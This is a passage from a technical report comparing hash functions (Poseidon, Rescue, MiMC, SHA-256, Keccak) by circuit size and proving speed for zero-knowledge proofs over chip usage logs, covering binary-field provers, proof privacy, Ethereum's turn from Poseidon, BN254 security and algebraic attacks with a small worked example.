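where c is the round's constant. If the table has w columns and T rows, and the rules have degree d, the proving cost is roughly proportional to w · T · d. STARKs, a family of proofs built from hash functions instead of elliptic curves, use this form. A cube takes two constraints in R1CS, but in an AIR it only raises the degree of the rule to three.

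### Poseidon, Rescue and MiMC

The S-box x⁵ takes three constraints in R1CS:

a = x · x

b = a · a

y = b · x

Poseidon at width 3 has 24 S-boxes in its full rounds and 57 in its partial rounds. Each S-box takes 3 constraints, so the total is 3 × (24 + 57) = 243. *Arion* (2023), which introduces a competing hash, uses the same formula for Poseidon. At width 5, Poseidon has 40 + 60 = 100 S-boxes and takes 300 constraints. Poseidon2 at width 4 has 88 S-boxes and takes 264 constraints. Its matrices take less computation than Poseidon's, but this doesn't reduce the number of constraints.

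A real circuit can be larger than the formula implies. Grassi and colleagues measured Poseidon in the proof library libsnark at 276 constraints for width 3 and 440 for width 5. They note that reaching the minimum requires some preprocessing to merge the linear steps of several partial rounds, so the extra constraints probably come from linear steps left separate.

Rescue applies an S-box to every element twice in each round, and checking a fifth root takes the same three constraints as computing a fifth power. At width 3, 16 rounds × 2 layers × 3 elements × 3 constraints make 288. At width 5, the ten rounds take 300, exactly as many as Poseidon. (One table in the Poseidon paper lists 268 for width 3, but that does not fit the round count. The paper's total for a hash tree with 30 levels, 8,640, works out at 288 per hash.)

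MiMC's best-known implementations use x⁷ in the fields of BN254 and BLS12-381. The designers' formula gives 255 / 2.807 = 90.8, rounded up to 91 rounds, and the library *Arkworks MiMC* uses 91 in both fields. Computing x⁷ takes four multiplications (x², x⁴, x⁶, x⁷), so a call takes 91 × 4 = 364 constraints. With x⁵ it would take slightly fewer, 110 × 3 = 330. The library's Feistel version has 220 rounds of x⁵ and takes 660 constraints.

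The order changes in an AIR, where Rescue can take fewer cells than Poseidon. Grassi and colleagues store only the inputs to Poseidon's S-boxes and put three partial rounds in one row. At width 3, Poseidon then needs 8 + 57/3 = 27 rows of three cells, or 81 cells, with rules of degree 5. A rule for Rescue can compute forward from the start of a round through the fifth power, compute backward from the end by undoing the fifth root, which is also a fifth power, and require the two results to match in the middle. The rule still has degree 5, and one row covers a whole round, so 16 rounds take about 48 cells. This saves nothing in R1CS, because every multiplication counts toward the size.

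These cells hold 255-bit numbers, so the 100 cells of Poseidon at width 5 hold 25,500 bits in total. Poseidon2 at width 24 over the 31-bit KoalaBear field has 8 × 24 + 23 = 215 S-boxes and needs one cell for each, but its cells hold only about 6,700 bits in total. Cell counts are therefore comparable only within one field.

### SHA-256: XORs, choices and carries

bellman, a zkSNARK library written in Rust, includes a SHA-256 circuit and a test that checks its size: 25,840 constraints for one 512-bit block. This leaves out 512 constraints to show that the input bits are bits. One can recover the total by going through the code.

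Rotating a word is free, because it only relabels the bits. XORing three rotated copies of a 32-bit word takes two constraints per bit, or 64 in all. Each of the 64 steps does this twice, for Σ₀ and Σ₁, at a cost of 128. Ch takes one constraint per bit:

e · (f − g) = Ch − g

Ch equals f when e is 1 and g when e is 0. Maj takes two constraints per bit. Together, Ch and Maj add 96 constraints to each step.

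Additions modulo 2³² also require the bits of the sum. With 4-bit words, 11 + 7 = 18, or 10010 in binary, and dropping the top bit leaves 2. Adding the words as field elements adds no constraints, but the prover must then supply every bit of the sum and show that each is 0 or 1. In a SHA-256 step, the new a is a sum of seven words and the new e is a sum of six, and each sum can be 35 bits long. Checking these 70 bits brings the step to 128 + 96 + 70 = 294 constraints.

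Each of the 48 computed schedule words takes 115 constraints for its XORs and 34 for the bits of its sum. The XORs take fewer than 128 because the shifts bring in zeros. The final feed-forward adds 198 constraints. Bellman packs seven of the equations linking sums to their bits into one constraint, so linking all the sums adds another 26.

The total is 64 × 294 + 48 × 149 + 198 + 26 = 26,192 constraints. The test uses SHA-256's fixed starting value, so some early operations act on constants and need no constraints. That saves 352 constraints and gives bellman's figure of 25,840. XOR accounts for a little over half of the circuit, Ch and Maj together for about a quarter, and the additions for about another quarter.

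### Keccak: four constraints per bit per round

Keccak has no additions, but its state is much larger. θ first computes the parity of 320 columns of five bits, which takes four XORs per column, or 1,280 constraints. It then XORs pairs of parities, which takes 320 constraints, and XORs the results into the state, which takes 1,600. ρ and π only move bits, so they take no constraints. χ takes one constraint for the AND and one for the XOR at each of the 1,600 positions. ι XORs the state with a known constant, which takes no constraints because flipping a bit b means writing 1 − b. A round takes 6,400 constraints, four for every bit of the state, and 24 rounds take 153,600.

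Vocdoni's *keccak256-circom* reports 150,848 constraints for a 32-byte input. This is 2,752 fewer than the 153,600 for 24 full rounds, and the difference matches the number of first-round operations that act only on zeros and padding.

Other Keccak circuits are bigger. The gnark library from Consensys uses 193,650 constraints for the permutation in Groth16. Polyhedra's *New speed record in proving Keccak* counts 185,856. Its count is higher mostly because it allows 4,480 constraints a round for θ, which is 1,280 too many and suggests that it counted the column parities twice. zkBob (2023) lists 220,856 for a 135-byte input and 440,472 for a 136-byte input, because the padding for the longer input requires a second block. A designer who quotes a constraint count should therefore name the circuit and the input length as well as the hash.

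Keccak is also large as an AIR. *Kecccak implementations* describes a table with 25 rows per permutation, 24 for the rounds and one to absorb the next block. The state alone fills 1,600 cells in each row, so the table has at least 40,000 cells, and its rules have degree 4. By the w · T · d measure, the table is about 400 times the size of Poseidon at width 3. Polygon Zero also stores intermediate bits from θ in every round, because the next operations rotate and XOR them.

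### The five side by side

The table uses the 352-bit record from the previous section, hashed together with the previous digest.

| Function | Constraints per call | Calls per record | Constraints per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, width 3 | 243 | 2 | 486 |
| Poseidon, width 5 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Rescue, width 3 | 288 | 2 | 576 |
| Rescue, width 5 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| MiMC, x⁷, record as key | 364 | 2 | 728 |
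| MiMC, Feistel sponge, x⁵ | 660 | 3 | 1,980 |
| SHA-256 (bellman) | 25,840 | 2 | about 52,000 |
| Keccak-256 (Vocdoni) | 150,848 | 1 | about 152,000 |

Keccak's figure is slightly higher per record than per call because a longer input leaves fewer constants in the first round. SHA3-256 would have the same figure, since it differs only in padding.

The algebraic hashes need so few constraints that other parts of the claim can make up a significant share of the total. If a record packs its count into the same field element as other data, the prover has to split that element into bits before adding up the counts. The split takes around 255 constraints, which nearly doubles the total for a record hashed with Poseidon at width 5. SHA-256 and Keccak circuits already represent the record as bits, so they don't need this extra step.

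A chip that writes one record an hour would log 8,760 records a year. Hashing them would take 2.6 million constraints with Poseidon at width 5, 460 million with SHA-256 and 1.3 billion with Keccak. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2025) gives 2²⁰ to 2²⁴ constraints, or roughly 1 to 17 million, as the typical workload of systems that prove the execution of Ethereum transactions. The Poseidon log would fit into one proof in that range. The SHA-256 log would need about 27 proofs of the largest size, and the Keccak log about 80.

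### When additions cost something

The algebraic hashes rank differently by circuit size in Plonk, another widely used zkSNARK. In Plonk's basic form, each equation, or gate, connects only three values, so a long sum needs several gates. *Benchmarking ZK-Friendly Hash Functions and SNARK Proving Systems for EVM-compatible Blockchains* (2024) compared five algebraic hashes and found that Poseidon, Poseidon2 and a relative called Neptune had the smallest circuits in R1CS, but MiMC had the smallest in Plonk.

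By a rough count, each round of MiMC takes five gates, one to add the record and four to compute the seventh power, which comes to 455 gates per call. Poseidon at width 3 takes 243 gates for its multiplications and six per round to apply the matrix, or 633 in total. Rewriting the partial rounds reduces this to about 520. MiMC's advantage mostly disappears for a usage log. Each record needs two MiMC calls, which take about 910 gates, or one call to Poseidon at width 5, which takes about 940.

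A designer can also change the gates. Grassi and colleagues worked out equations tailored to Poseidon's rounds, which cut the prover's elliptic-curve multiplications at width 3 from 21,450 to 910 per call.

### Lookup tables

SHA-256 and Keccak have large counts because their circuits handle one bit at a time. A lookup argument avoids this by letting the prover show that a group of values appears in a fixed public table. For example, a table with 65,536 rows can list every pair of bytes with their XOR. One lookup then replaces eight XOR constraints and also shows that the inputs are bytes, without splitting them into bits.

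Aztec's *bb::stdlib::keccak* class reference describes a scheme that needs a smaller circuit. It writes each bit of a 64-bit lane as a digit in base 11, so adding two lanes never produces a carry. For example, adding 1011 and 0110 digit by digit gives 1121, and replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0 gives 1101, which is the XOR of the two inputs. The additions are field operations, which add little to the circuit, and a lookup table replaces several digits at once. Base 11 suits θ, which XORs two columns of five bits, because ten bits sum to at most 10.

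χ becomes a sum as well. For bits A, B and C, the expression 1 + 2A − B + C runs from 0 to 4, and the output bit is 1 exactly when the sum is 2 or 3. The AND has disappeared into the table. With these methods Aztec's circuit takes 17,329 constraints for a one-block Keccak hash, roughly a ninth of Vocdoni's count. Rotation is no longer free, however, since the prover has to cut a lane into pieces and reassemble them. ρ takes 248 gates a round.

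Aztec's *SHA-256 Circuit Implementation* applies the same idea with six tables. For Ch, it computes e + 2f + 3g, which lies between 0 and 6 and determines the output bit. Zcash's *16-bit table chip for SHA-256* uses a single table that inserts a zero between neighbouring bits. Adding two of these spread-out words gives a sum of 0, 1 or 2 in each pair of positions, so the lower bit is the XOR and the upper bit is the AND.

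When a circuit uses lookups, its constraint count leaves out the work of processing the table and proving that the looked-up values belong to it. Polyhedra puts Keccak at about 27,264 constraints with byte-sized lookups but warns that the tables could cancel the gain. Lookups suit a long log because thousands of hashes can share the same tables within one proof.

### Batching and keccacheck

*Keccacheck* (Kostrzewa, Klein et al., 2025) reduces the count to fewer than 4,000 constraints per Keccak permutation by proving many permutations together. It builds on the GKR protocol, which treats a computation as a stack of layers. The prover makes a claim about the output layer, and the sum-check procedure uses random numbers from the verifier to reduce it to a claim about the layer below. This repeats down to the input, which the verifier checks directly. The number of exchanges grows only with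 the logarithm of the batch size, so a large batch takes little more work to check than a small one.

In keccacheck, the verifier of this inner proof is itself a circuit inside an ordinary SNARK. The outer circuit handles the input and output states but none of the bits in the 24 rounds between them. Those two states total 3,200 bits per permutation, which is consistent with a count somewhat below 4,000. Kostrzewa and colleagues report that the method becomes competitive at 16 permutations and reduces the work more than tenfold at 512 or more.

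A usage log can supply batches of that size. The chip has to compute the chain one link at a time, but the prover already has every digest, so it can treat all the links as one batch if the outer circuit checks that each output feeds into the next input. With one permutation per record, a chip that writes a record every hour reaches 512 permutations in about three weeks.

The figure of 4,000 leaves out most of the prover's work on the hash itself. The prover still has to compute all 24 rounds of every permutation and produce the sum-check messages for them, but this work adds no constraints. *Using GKR inside a SNARK to reduce the cost of hash verification* applies the approach to MiMC and explains that it can still reduce proving time because the prover needs slow elliptic-curve operations only for the inputs and outputs, two per permutation, and uses much faster field arithmetic for everything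 in between. The constraint count is a fair measure of proving work when every step of the hash produces constraints, but here it covers only the outer proof.

Even at 4,000 constraints, a record hashed with Keccak needs about 13 times as many constraints as one hashed with Poseidon at width 5. In plain R1CS, it needs about 500 times as many. Batching MiMC or Poseidon in the same way would widen the gap again.

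## Choosing a proof system and measuring how long the proof takes

In a prime field, Keccak needs about 500 times as many constraints per record as Poseidon, and measured proving times show a similar gap. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* timed the proof library Plonky3 on four threads of an Intel desktop processor. In batches of 65,536, Plonky3 proved 833,000 Poseidon2 permutations a second and 1,610 Keccak permutations a second, a ratio of 517. In June 2026, a research prototype called Flock proved 30,700 Keccak permutations a second on one laptop core. Per core, Plonky3's rate for Poseidon2 is less than ten times Flock's rate for Keccak. Most of Flock's speed comes from working in a binary field.

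### Why XOR is free in a binary field

Buterin (2024) explains in *Binius* that SNARKs based on elliptic curves need 256-bit integers to be secure, while STARKs can use much smaller fields. But a hash like Keccak works on single bits, and storing one bit in even a 31-bit number wastes most of the space. Chugh puts the witness for one Keccak permutation at about 12 KiB. A prover over the 254-bit field of the curve BN254 stores each of those bits as a 254-bit number, which takes about 3 MB. *Succinct Arguments over Towers of Binary Fields* (Diamond and Posen, 2023) introduced Binius, a proof system that avoids this overhead even in the field with only two elements.

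Arithmetic in that field is modulo 2, so addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. The prime-field formula for XOR, a + b − 2ab, reduces to a + b because 2 = 0. An R1CS circuit therefore needs one constraint for each AND and none for the XORs, which reduces Keccak's permutation from about 150,000 constraints to 38,400.

SHA-256 needs about 22,700 ANDs per block by direct count. Each of its 64 steps uses 32 ANDs for Ch, 32 for Maj and 31 for each of seven additions, one per carry. The message schedule and the feed-forward add another 4,700. Measured in ANDs, Keccak's permutation is 1.7 times as large as a SHA-256 block, compared with nearly six times in a prime field. A usage record needs two SHA-256 blocks but only one Keccak permutation, so Keccak needs fewer ANDs per record.

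A field with two elements is too small for the random checks these proofs rely on. The prover encodes all its bits as a polynomial, and the verifier asks for the polynomial's value at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false answer rarely passes if there are many points to choose from. Flock therefore keeps its data as bits but draws the random points from a field with 2¹²⁸ elements.

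The elements of that field are 128-bit strings. Adding them is still XOR. Multiplying them means treating each string's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, multiplying the polynomials, and using a fixed rule to replace high powers of x with lower ones. With 3-bit strings and the rule x³ = x + 1, for example, 101 + 011 = 110, and 101 × 011 = (x² + 1)(x + 1) = x³ + x² + x + 1 = x², or 100.

A Flock proof has three main parts. The prover first commits to the bits of every hash in the batch. A procedure called zerocheck then shows that every AND has the right output, and another called lincheck shows that the inputs to the ANDs are the right XORs of the committed bits. Every hash in the batch uses the same circuit, so the verifier needs a circuit description for only one hash.

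### Measured rates

Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026), in *Flock*, timed their prover on an Apple M4 Max. On a single core, it proved 42,100 SHA-256 compressions (each processing one 512-bit block) or 30,700 Keccak permutations a second, according to Rothblum's announcement for the proof-software company Succinct. Proving SHA-256 took about 170 times as long as computing it, and proving Keccak took about 245 times as long as computing it. These ratios would be higher against the fastest hashing code, because the baseline computes one hash at a time and doesn't use Apple's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3.

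Flock proved SHA-256 eight to nine times as fast as Binius64, the successor to Binius, and more than 500 times as fast as the best elliptic-curve SNARK that Bünz and colleagues measured. On a single core, it was 1.8 times as fast as Hashcaster, an earlier binary-field prover for Keccak.

Two months later, *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) applied an existing proof system, Spartan, to a binary field. On twelve cores of an M4 Max, it proved 401,000 SHA-256 compressions or 287,000 Keccak permutations a second. At comparable security, it was 16 to 38 times as fast as Plonky3 on standard hashes, 6 to 16 times as fast as Binius64 and four times as fast as Hashcaster. Its peak rates matched or exceeded Flock's, and Flock needed 5.3 times as much memory to reach its peak Keccak rate. These numbers go out of date quickly, as the version of 27 August reported 255,000 SHA-256 compressions a second and the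 revision of 3 September 401,000.

The table compares these rates with the best ones in *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, whose Intel machine was an i9-13900K. Stwo is another prime-field prover.

| Prover | Hash | Processor | Proved per second | Per core or thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plonky3 | Poseidon2, width 16 | Intel, 4 threads | 965,000 | 241,000 |
| Stwo | Poseidon2, width 16 | Intel, 4 threads | 455,000 | 114,000 |
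| Plonky3 | Keccak | Intel, 4 threads | 2,330 | 580 |
| Binius | Keccak | Intel, 4 threads | 3,000 | 750 |
| Hashcaster | Keccak | Intel, 4 threads | 36,400 | 9,100 |
| Flock | SHA-256 | M4 Max, 1 core | 42,100 | 42,100 |
| Flock | Keccak | M4 Max, 1 core | 30,700 | 30,700 |
| BinarySpartan | SHA-256 | M4 Max, 12 cores | 401,000 | 33,400 |
| BinarySpartan | Keccak | M4 Max, 12 cores | 287,000 | 23,900 |

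The last column is a rough guide because the processors differ, and the choice of processor can matter more than the choice of prover. Fractalyze, which made *flock-zorch*, an independent version of Flock for graphics cards, timed the original Flock on a Ryzen 9 9950X, a fast desktop processor. It proved 49,152 Keccak permutations in 9.7 seconds, about 5,000 a second. It was this slow because Flock's fastest code exists only for ARM processors such as Apple's. An RTX 5090 graphics card finished the same batch in 0.59 seconds, about 84,000 a second. With only 49 permutations, the graphics card was slower than the Ryzen.

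Provers also differ in how hard it is to forge a proof. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of 128 bits of provable security for provers of Ethereum blocks. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* puts its Binius and Hashcaster settings at 100 bits. It also warns that its Poseidon2 rates are slightly optimistic, because Plonky3 and Stwo would need a larger field to reach 128 bits. Starknet's documentation lists security levels of 96 to 100 bits for five established provers.

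For a usage log, 100 bits of security should be enough if the estimate is right. Ten thousand accelerators, each making ten billion attempts a second, would take about 400 million years to make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The security level still matters when comparing provers, because a designer can make almost any prover look faster by lowering it.

### Ninety days of records from 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 chips each write one record an hour for 90 days. The resulting 216 million records need 432 million SHA-256 compressions or 216 million Keccak permutations. At BinarySpartan's rates, one laptop would take about 18 minutes to prove the SHA-256 compressions or about 13 minutes to prove the Keccak permutations. On four threads, Plonky3 would take about 37 hours for Keccak and about nine minutes for Poseidon2, with two width-16 calls per record. Poseidon2 in Plonky3 would need about a quarter of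 the processor time of Keccak in BinarySpartan and about a sixth of that of SHA-256.

The saving hardly matters at this logging rate. The whole fleet writes only about 28 records a second, and Flock can prove Keccak about a thousand times faster than that on a single M4 Max core. Proving speed becomes a constraint if the chips log much more often. If each chip logged every kernel, at the ten kernels a second that Petrie and Aarne estimate, the fleet would write a million records a second. Keeping up would take at least four laptops at BinarySpartan's Keccak rate, and more if a record no longer fitted into one permutation.

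A chip has to compute its chain in order, but the owner already has every digest, so several machines can prove different parts of the chain in parallel. One machine can prove links 1 to 1,000 and another links 1,001 to 2,000, as long as both use the same h₁₀₀₀. Flock suits this because it proves many copies of one circuit together, along with the connections between their inputs and outputs. Bünz and colleagues list hash chains among the computations it can prove.

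If the owner kept only the records, the digests have to be recomputed first. Rothblum's baseline implies about seven million SHA-256 compressions a second on one core, so recomputing the digests would add about a minute.

The 18 and 13 minutes cover only the hashing, but adding up the counts takes little more time. Each link can pass a running total to the next along with the digest, and a 128-bit addition takes 127 ANDs, about 0.3% of the ANDs in a Keccak permutation.

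Signatures could take longer if the owner wants to hide the 100,000 chain heads, because the proof must then show that each one has a valid signature. The usual elliptic-curve signatures use arithmetic modulo large primes, which is slow to prove in a binary field. Hash-based signatures suit a binary field better. Rothblum cites about 160 hash computations per signature for a scheme proposed for Ethereum. For 100,000 chips, that is 16 million hash computations, which would take about 40 seconds to prove at BinarySpartan's SHA-256 rate if each needs one compression.

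### Whether the proof hides the records

A short proof can still leak information. The prover sends values computed from the witness and opens parts of the encoded data, which can help a verifier test guesses about a record. A zero-knowledge proof masks this information with random values.

A designer should assume that the published rates for Flock and BinarySpartan are for proofs that do not hide the records. Bünz and colleagues call Flock a SNARK, and Setty calls BinarySpartan the same, whereas Setty's 2019 paper *Spartan* introduced the original system as a family of zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge SNARKs). Succinct's *VEIL* warns that hash-based proof systems in general offer no privacy on their own. Many of the fast provers for Poseidon2 are hash-based.

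One remedy is to add a second proof, which shows in zero knowledge that the first is valid. This can be slow, because the second proof has to repeat all the hashing that the first proof's verifier does. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit the zero-knowledge layer to the algebraic part, without the hashing. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal puts the extra proving time at about 3%, which would raise the 18 minutes for SHA-256 to about 18 and a half.

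VEIL works with proof systems that are hash-based and multilinear, meaning that no variable in their polynomials has a power above one. Flock and BinarySpartan are both of this kind, but someone would still have to build and test VEIL with either one. Machine-checked proofs in the language Lean establish VEIL's security properties. Dalal and colleagues point out that people still have to check that the Lean statements match the paper and any program based on it.

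Binius64 already has zero knowledge built in, according to its co-creator Jim Posen. It also handles arbitrary circuits over 64-bit words, so it can prove more complicated claims than Flock can. Based on Setty's comparison, proving the fleet's SHA-256 log on the same laptop would take roughly two to five hours, plus any time the masking adds. That is much longer than 18 minutes but still practical for a quarterly report. Another option under development is *Longfellow ZK* (2026), an Internet-Draft for a scheme that hides the witness by design.

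### Recursion and the hash inside the prover

The prover may not have enough memory to cover all the fleet's records in one proof. Hashcaster used 20 GB of memory to prove about a million Keccak permutations. In batches of that size, the fleet would need 206 proofs, each covering about 485 chips and taking up just under 1 MB. A verifier could easily download and check 200 MB once a quarter. But the separate proofs would reveal 206 subtotals, unless each one hides its subtotal in a commitment and a final proof adds them up.

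Recursion combines the proofs into one. The prover runs the verifier on each of the 206 proofs and proves that it accepted them all. In a hash-based system, most of the verifier's work is hashing. The prover puts its data in a hash tree, and the verifier asks for random entries and recomputes the path from each entry to the root. With the 256 queries used in *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* and a tree 21 levels deep, the verifier computes about 5,400 hashes. In a prime field, these hashes would take about 139 million constraints with SHA-256 and 1.3 million with Poseidon at width 3. Many prime-field provers therefore use Poseidon or Poseidon2 internally.

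A design has two hash functions to choose, one for the log and one for the prover. A chip might write its log with SHA-256 while the owner proves the total with a system that uses Poseidon2 internally. If someone broke Poseidon2, the owner could forge new proofs, but the signed log would remain intact and the verifier could require a different prover. Breaking the log's hash would be worse, because the owner could then find false records that match an old signed head, and changing the prover would not expose them.

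Flock uses SHA-256 for the random challenges in its own proofs, so a SHA-256 log and a Flock proof would both depend on the same well-studied function. But Flock proves batches of a fixed circuit, and a recursive verifier is a larger program with many different parts. Rothblum reports that Succinct is exploring how to add Flock's methods to its general-purpose prover, SP1.

### Ethereum's turn from Poseidon

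Ethereum's researchers faced a similar choice on a much larger scale. They planned to replace its signatures with hash-based ones that resist quantum computers, and to combine thousands of these signatures in each proof. Poseidon was the natural choice because it was fast to prove. But on 13 August 2026, Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon in favour of SHA or BLAKE, another family of bit-based hashes, for Ethereum's base layer.

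In *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Ivezic (2026) attributes the decision to faster provers. Nobody had published a practical attack on Poseidon's recommended versions, though the Foundation's research programme hadn't produced a reliable estimate of how hard such an attack would be. Binary-field provers had removed most of the reason to accept a newer hash. Drake described the lesson as "hash-friendly SNARKs" instead of SNARK-friendly hashes.

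Rothblum gives another argument for standard hashes, which is that Poseidon is fast to prove only in the field it was designed for, so choosing it commits the designer to proof systems that use that field. SHA-256 gives the same digest whatever the prover. Rothblum co-authored Flock and so isn't neutral, but also sits on the advisory board of the Foundation's Poseidon programme, as Ivezic notes. The argument is stronger for a chip, because it may stay in use through several generations of provers.

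Ethereum's change is still a research plan. The Foundation has not named a hash function, and Ethereum's developers have not adopted or deployed anything. Drake also cited about a million hashes a second on a laptop, well above the rates Bünz and colleagues published for SHA-256 or Keccak. Part of that figure comes from an automated project with no published method.

Fast proving matters less for a usage log than for Ethereum. Ivezic estimates that Ethereum would have to prove around 374,000 hashes per second to keep up, whereas a chip owner who reports once a quarter can let the prover run overnight.

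### Where Poseidon is still easier to use

The main practical reason to choose an algebraic hash is the availability of established provers. SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM are zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so a developer can write the whole audit in a language such as Rust. Flock does not accept arbitrary programs, and Rothblum advises against using it in production yet. A fixed circuit is enough to check a hash, a sequence number and a running total for every record, but it would be awkward for an audit that, say, matches each chip's data transfers with those of other chips to avoid counting the same work twice.

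zkVMs can prove SHA-256 and Keccak too, but a general program is slow. Rothblum puts their overhead at four to six orders of magnitude above ordinary computation. The fleet's SHA-256 log takes about a minute to compute on one core, so proving it would take between a week and two years of processor time, unless the zkVM had a dedicated circuit for the hash. A mature prover can still contain serious mistakes. Ivezic reports that in March the security firm OtterSec found the same flaw in six proof systems, including Binius64. The flaw lay in how they derived random challenges from the prover's messages.

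Poseidon also suits devices with little memory. In *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, Plonky3 proved 16,384 Poseidon2 permutations in 17 milliseconds with 45 MB of memory, while Hashcaster took 677 milliseconds and 334 MB for the same number of Keccak permutations. The lower memory use would matter if a small processor beside the accelerator had to produce the proof, but much less if the owner copies the records to a server and produces the proof there, which the log's design allows.

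An algebraic hash designed for a binary field showed only a small gain over Keccak. In the same benchmark, Binius proved about 4,600 permutations a second for Vision, a binary-field relative of Rescue, compared with 3,000 for Keccak.

### BN254 and the risk of choosing a field

On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published *A security warning about the BN254 curve*. *Assume it's cooked* (White, 2026) quotes the Foundation's advice that the curve "should now be treated as insecure". *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the danger comes from today's computers rather than future quantum ones. The Foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service that held about $491 million, to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. It did not disclose the weakness or what an attack would cost.

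Drake separately wrote that users should assume practical attacks are "within reach of well-resourced adversaries". A company with a data centre full of accelerators is such an adversary. Confidence in the curve had already declined after mathematicians improved a method for attacking curves of this kind. Zellic's *BN254 security level* put its security at around 102 bits, and Zcash moved to another curve, BLS12-381, because of the improved attack.

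The warning does not mean that anyone has broken Poseidon over BN254's field. The curve has a prime number of points, r, and proof systems built on it do their arithmetic modulo r. Poseidon uses the same arithmetic but none of the curve's points, and breaking the curve gives an attacker no known help in finding a Poseidon collision. It does let the attacker break a proof system such as Groth16, whose public parameters are curve points computed from secret numbers. Anyone who recovers those numbers can prove false statements.

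Suppose a chip has been logging with Poseidon over BN254's scalar field because Groth16 proofs were short and fast to make. Its records and signed heads are still sound, but a cautious verifier would no longer accept a new Groth16 proof over BN254. Proving the same log with a binary-field prover would be very slow. Poseidon at width 5 needs 300 multiplications of 254-bit numbers, and each takes 254² = 64,516 ANDs if done bit by bit. Each record would then need more than 19 million ANDs, about 500 times as many as with Keccak. Better multiplication methods would reduce this, but probably not to Keccak's level.

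A hash-based prover could instead work modulo the same r without using the curve. The Poseidon circuit would stay small, but the proofs would be much larger and arithmetic in the 254-bit field would be slower.

BLS12-381 is the usual replacement for BN254, but it has a different field, so the chip would need a new version of Poseidon to keep proofs fast. BLS12-381 may also need replacing eventually. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026), Buterin no longer considers it comfortably secure and thinks states may be able to attack it.

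Hashing over a small field avoids elliptic curves but still ties the log to one family of provers. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* ran Poseidon2 over the KoalaBear field in Plonky3 and modulo 2³¹ − 1 in Stwo. The Stwo version uses fifth powers instead of cubes and has 14 partial rounds instead of 20. If a chip signs digests from one version, a prover built for the other cannot prove them quickly.

A log hashed with SHA-256 or Keccak can move to another prover without any change to the chip or its old records. Its proofs may still depend on BN254, because zkVMs such as SP1 and RISC Zero have offered to shorten their final proof by wrapping it in Groth16 over that curve. To avoid that dependence, the verifier would have to refuse the wrapped proof and ask for the longer one inside it, along with some other way to hide the records.

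## How algebraic attacks work, and what they have done to MiMC and Rescue

MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon are quick to prove because they can be written as short equations, but an attacker can try to solve the same equations. The prover already knows the records and only has to show that they satisfy the equations, while a forger fixes the output and solves for the unknown part of the input. *Why do all these primitives defined over rings/prime fields get broken?* (Perrin, 2026) lists five hashes for zero-knowledge proofs with known attacks on their full number of rounds. Cryptanalysts attacked four of the five by solving polynomial equations.

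### Degree and the cost of finding a root

Cryptanalysts usually test a permutation on the CICO problem, short for "constrained input, constrained output". In CICO-1, the attacker looks for an input with a zero in one chosen position whose output also has a zero in a chosen position. CICO-k requires k zeros in the input and k in the output. Over a field of size q, guessing solves CICO-k after about q^k tries, so an attack is interesting only if it takes less work.

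When the rounds contain only small powers, the attacker can write every round as a polynomial in a single unknown. *Algebraic Attacks against Some Arithmetization-Oriented Primitives* (Bariant, Bouvier and colleagues, 2022) does this with the Feistel version of MiMC. It starts from the state (X, 0), computes each round in terms of X, and sets one element of the output to zero. Each cube triples the degree, but the last round's cube affects only the other output element, so r rounds give an equation of degree 3^(r−1).

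To solve it, they used the fact that every element x of a field with q elements satisfies x^q = x. The roots of the polynomial X^q − X are therefore all the elements of the field, and the roots of its greatest common divisor with the attack's polynomial are the solutions that lie in the field. There are usually only one or two, and they are easy to extract. The work grows only slightly faster than the degree. In a 64-bit field, Bariant and colleagues could handle degrees up to about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion. Each additional round of cubing roughly triples the work, and the degree passes 2¹²⁸ after 81 rounds.

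This approach fails against Rescue because the degree of its cube roots is too high. The attacker can instead introduce a new unknown, z, for each root and write z³ = (the value under the root). The equations then have degree three, but there are many unknowns, and the attacker has to eliminate all but one.

### Two rounds on paper

A small example modulo 11, where cubing is invertible, shows how the elimination works. The state has two elements. Round one cubes both, replaces (a, b) with (a + b, a + 2b), and adds 1 to the first element and 3 to the second. Round two takes the cube root of both, applies the same replacement, and adds 1 to the second element. In Rescue, these two rounds would count as one. The task is to find an x for which the input (x, 0) gives an output whose second element is 0.

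After round one the state is (x³ + 1, x³ + 3). Calling its cube roots z and w gives three equations:

z³ = x³ + 1

w³ = x³ + 3

z + 2w + 1 = 0

According to the last equation, z = −(2w + 1). Substituting this into the first gives (2w + 1)³ + x³ + 1 = 0. Expanding the cube and replacing w³ with x³ + 3 leaves a quadratic in w:

w² + 6w + 9x³ + 4 = 0

Now w has to go as well. It appears in this quadratic and in w³ = x³ + 3, and the two must agree on its value. The resultant of two polynomials is an expression in their coefficients that equals zero exactly when they have a common root. For Aw² + Bw + C and w³ − U it is

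A³U² + B³U + C³ − 3ABCU

With ordinary numbers, for example, w² + w − 6 and w³ − 8 share the root 2, and the expression comes to 64 + 8 − 216 + 144 = 0. In the toy, A = 1, B = 6, C = 9x³ + 4 and U = x³ + 3, which gives

3x⁹ + 8x⁶ + 8x³ + 10 = 0

Trying the eleven possible values of x³ shows that only 3 works, so x = 9. Running the toy forward from (9, 0) confirms this. Cubing gives (3, 0), mixing gives (3, 3), and adding the constants gives (4, 6). Taking cube roots then gives (5, 8), mixing gives (2, 10), and adding the final constant gives (2, 0).

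With only eleven inputs, trying them all would have been quicker. In a 255-bit field, the same two rounds still give an equation of degree 9, but guessing would take about 2²⁵⁵ tries.

### Gröbner bases, resultants and interpolation

A Gröbner basis is a rewritten system of equations with the same solutions as the original. In the most useful form, one equation has a single unknown and the others follow from it. For the toy, one such basis is

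9w³ + w² + 6w + 10 = 0

x³ = w³ − 3

z = −2w − 1

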